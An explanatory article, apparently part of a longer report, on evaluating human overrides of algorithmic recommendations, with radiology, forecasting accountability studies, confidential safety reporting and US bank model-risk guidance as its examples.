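A success rate of 60% would be valuable, since she would prevent three errors for every two she caused. But her hospital would need nearly ten years to establish that rate, and would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

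The formula assumes that the overrides are independent. If a faulty scanner leads her to dismiss five flags in one night, the hospital learns little more from those five results than it would from one. When overrides come in groups of five and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the hospital needs 1 + (4 × 0.5) = 3 times as many overrides, or 582.

A 50% success rate is the right benchmark for a doctor's overrides only if missing a disease and raising a false alarm are equally bad. If missing a disease is nine times as bad, she should dismiss an algorithm's flag only when she is at least 90% sure that the patient is healthy. To distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one, the hospital would need about 240 dismissed flags with known outcomes.

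Testing many people also produces false positives. If 40 radiologists all made overrides that were no better than chance, about two would still look different from chance at the 5% significance level, one seeming better and the other worse.

A personal success rate is close to meaningless for someone who rarely overrides, but the hospital can pool overrides across radiologists. Thirty radiologists who each override 20 times a year produce 600 overrides. That is enough to find out whether the department's overrides help, and perhaps whether those based on an older scan do better than those based on how a spot looks, though the latter comparison depends on the quality of the reason codes. Tests for private information can also use the pooled decisions.

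If the hospital needs a number for one person, it can combine her results with those of her colleagues. Suppose she was right in four of five overrides and her colleagues are right 55% of the time. Treating the colleagues' average as if it were 20 extra overrides gives

(4 + 0.55 × 20) / (5 + 20) = 60%

This is a more sensible estimate than 80%. The number 20 is based on a judgement about how much radiologists differ. If they differ a lot, the number should be smaller, so that her own results count for more.

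Recording people's judgements before they see the algorithm's recommendation can also help organisations assess their accuracy. A radiologist who overrides 20 flags a year may read thousands of scans. If she enters an estimate for each, the hospital can compare them all with later diagnoses. Her accuracy on ordinary scans won't show exactly how good she is at rejecting flags, but it is better evidence than a few overrides.

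Scores can also change how people behave. Suppose a radiologist overrides ten flags when she is nearly certain, and is right nine times. She doubts another 20 flags, and would be right to reject 12 of them. Rejecting all 20 would prevent 12 errors and cause eight, but her success rate would fall from 90% to 70%. If the hospital ranks people by success rate, she has a reason to let the 20 flags stand. If it instead subtracts the errors she causes from those she prevents, rejecting them raises her score from eight to 12.

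### Combining human and machine estimates

An organisation can use both a person's judgement and the software's, but people tend to combine them badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. The participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights each time, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

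Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 600 for each of two products. A manager knows that a festival will add about 200 to sales of the first, so she predicts 800. She has no extra information about the second, but has a hunch that it will sell 500. If she always averages her prediction with the algorithm's, her forecasts will be 700 and 550. The first leaves out half of the sales she expects the festival to add, and the second is 50 lower because of a hunch.

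A better method is to start from the algorithm's 600 and change it only for facts the algorithm lacks, which gives 800 with the festival and 600 without it. When Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to do this, prediction error fell by 34%. In another experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced error by 25%. The method also leaves a good record, since an entry such as "festival, +200" shows both the reason for the change and its size.

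These experiments took place online, so they don't show how managers would behave at work. Asking for the size of an adjustment worked less well in Goodwin's experiment.

Professionals make a related mistake when they and the software look at the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were unrelated to what they had seen themselves. Suppose half of all patients with a certain kind of spot have a bleed, and that the radiologist's reading and the software's prediction would each, on its own, raise the chance to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two relied on unrelated evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, a chance of about 94%. If both reacted to the same bright edge, the second opinion would add nothing and the chance would still be 80%. The radiologists also gave the AI's prediction too little weight.

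Software could instead combine the radiologist's estimate with the AI's, using a formula based on past cases. Fildes and colleagues built statistical models of this general kind to remove the biases they had found in planners' changes. For example, if a planner's increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been, a formula can halve the next one.

Agarwal and colleagues note that people may respond strategically to a system that combines their estimates with the software's. Suppose the system averages the two estimates and reports a bleed if the average is above 50%. A radiologist who puts the chance of a bleed at 30%, and sees the software's estimate of 81%, knows that the average will be 55.5%. If she thinks the scan is normal, she can stop the system from reporting a bleed by entering anything below 19%. The hospital would then have a false record of her judgement. Collecting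 her estimate before she sees the software's would make this harder.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* takes the opposite approach and changes the recommendation. It describes a way to choose advice that allows for people sometimes not following it, whereas most software assumes they always will. A plan that works only if a doctor accepts every step may be worse than a simpler one that still works if the doctor rejects a few. An investigator would need to know that the software was designed this way, because the recommendation on file might not be the action it rated best.

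### More discretion for people with proven skill

A hospital could let staff who override well do so freely, and ask those who override badly to get a colleague's approval. The bail judges' results give this some support, since differences in their skill seemed to last. But it was hard to tell which judges deserved more freedom, and no field trial seems to have tested the arrangement.

Requiring approval for every override could perpetuate itself, because someone under that rule will make fewer overrides and take longer to build a record that would justify more discretion. A hospital might use seniority instead, but seniority did not predict performance among the bail judges. Skill also varies by task, so a good record on brain scans is weak evidence of skill with chest X-rays.

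Dividing cases between people and AI may work better than dividing up the staff. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most diagnoses were best left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Their AI dates from 2019, and newer software would presumably take a larger share. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement properly, many more patients would benefit from having both. Withholding recommendations in uncertain cases can also relieve the pressure to comply.

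When the AI decides alone, there is no override, and possibly nobody has looked at the scan. A patient's family would have to take their questions to the managers who decided the AI could be trusted with that kind of case.

### Judging the process or the outcome

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In the 2017 interview, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. It helps only when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know.

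Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model predicting that people who know what their audience thinks will take the easy option of agreeing with it. If staff know that their department head trusts the software, having to explain their decisions to the head may simply lead them to override it less often.

Many researchers have favoured process accountability because outcomes depend partly on luck. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to three kinds of accountability and asked them up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date.

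Forecasters in the process group received scores for their reasoning and effort. Half of the score came from measures such as how often they updated forecasts and how many links they included. The other half came from trained raters, who read the forecasters' written reasons without seeing their forecasts or names. On average, about 11 people rated each explanation. The outcome group received scores only for accuracy, and a hybrid group received both kinds of score.

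Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that occurs, and so 25% to its not occurring, scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. These are the scores for each group's average forecast:

| What forecasters had to answer for | Average Brier score |
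|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Outcome | 0.277 |

The outcome group was the most accurate, and its lead over the process group grew during the tournament. But the process group's explanations did more to improve the forecasts of people who read them. A hospital might accept slightly worse decisions from one radiologist if that radiologist's notes help ten others make better ones.

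Another group, which wasn't held accountable for anything, did much worse, scoring 0.411. Chang and colleagues caution that this group wasn't well matched to the others and had no training. They also tested only one version of process accountability, which rewarded people for adding links and may not be the best version.

*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) reports a smaller experiment in which people learned from repeated cases how several clues predicted an uncertain outcome. Holding people accountable for their process led them to stick too closely to the rules, while holding them accountable for outcomes led them to stray too far. Two further studies suggested that group norms can offset both tendencies. Norms that focused people on themselves reduced the excessive conformity, and norms that focused them on others reduced the excessive deviation.

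If a hospital's standard procedure is to follow the software, process accountability may discourage overrides, including good ones. Managers could counter this by making it part of the procedure to look for facts the software lacks.

The effect of process accountability also seems to depend on the kind of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that it improved judgements on simple tasks but not on complex ones, in which the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Reading a scan is probably closer to a complex task. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports experiments in which having to justify a judgement made no difference.

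People can manipulate both systems. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* describes how managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Under process accountability, people can end up putting their effort into looking rigorous. For example, a radiologist could tick "compared with older scans" without opening any.

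Forecasters in the tournament got results on many questions, so luck had a chance to even out. A radiologist with 20 overrides a year has too few results for that. It would be fairer to judge her by whether she checked the older scan and had a sensible reason, and to use outcomes to judge the department, the software and the procedures.

### Reporting without punishment

People may hide mistakes if admitting them leads to punishment. US aviation addresses this with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents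 or crimes. NASA has no power to punish pilots, which matters because they would be less likely to confide in an agency that does.

American hospitals can send similar reports to outside patient safety organisations, and a 2005 federal law generally keeps that material out of malpractice suits. A radiologist could use such a system to report that she nearly dismissed a real bleed after a run of false alarms. The hospital would not have learned of this from a complaint, and if five colleagues reported the same thing, it could change the cut-off for alarms.

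Confidential reporting systems are poor at measuring how often something happens. If reports about dismissed flags rise from 10 to 30 in a year, radiologists may be making more mistakes, or they may have started to trust the reporting system. Filing a confidential report also doesn't fulfil anyone's duty to explain. The family of the man with the missed bleed can't read the report, and the radiologist can't make facts in the man's medical record confidential by repeating them there.

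The aviation rule is also hard to transfer to overrides because it protects people who broke a rule by accident, whereas an override is a deliberate choice that the person had the authority to make. A hospital would have to say which choices it protects. It might protect every override made in good faith and exclude those made while drunk or to hide an earlier mistake. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a radiologist who dismissed a flag after a two-second look. A reviewer who knows that the patient collapsed may be less inclined to call that good faith.

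### What US bank regulators ask for

In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told bank managers to review how overrides of credit scores performed. It had found that some banks made too many overrides. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quotes a warning that a bank that often overrides scores may not treat all applicants alike.

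In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on models, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. Under this guidance, banks should document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track their outcomes (OCC, 2011). If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve results, the model often needs revision.

Under this approach, organisations review the model as well as the person. A hospital using it would treat a radiologist's tenth dismissal of the same kind of flag as a reason to examine the software. But successful overrides don't always call for a new model. Events such as a broken lift or a broken leg may be too rare to include in one, so it may be best to keep a person who can notice them.

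Tracking the results of overrides is difficult. Suppose a model recommends refusing 200 applicants and predicts that 15% of them would default. Loan officers lend to them anyway, and 16 of them (8%) default. The officers evidently chose applicants who were safer than the model predicted. But if the bank loses money whenever defaults exceed 5%, it would have done better to refuse all 200. The bank will also never learn whether applicants whom officers turned down against the model's advice would have repaid.

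On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), doesn't contain the word "override".

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Overrides** | Document them, evaluate the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| **Expert judgement built into a model** | Test it against outcomes | Kept |
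| **Critical review by independent experts** | A guiding principle | Kept |
| **Documentation** | Covers overrides explicitly | Can support tracking of "recommendations, responses, and exceptions" |
| **Review of each model** | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| **Generative and agentic AI** | No mention | Excluded |

A bank could count overrides as "exceptions", but the guidance doesn't tell it to. The passage on expert judgement covers judgement that developers build into a model, not a loan officer's decision to reject its output. Banks can keep tracking overrides when they monitor a model's performance, and large ones may well do so.

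However, banks face less pressure to track overrides. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scores, so the OCC dropped both instructions to track overrides on the same day.

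SR 26-2 still covers conventional statistical models and other forms of AI, such as a machine-learning credit score. It doesn't cover simple fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The regulators also excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. In April they said they planned to ask for comments on how banks use these tools. Under SR 26-2, if a loan officer rejects a generative AI assistant's advice, the bank decides whether anyone should record the reason.
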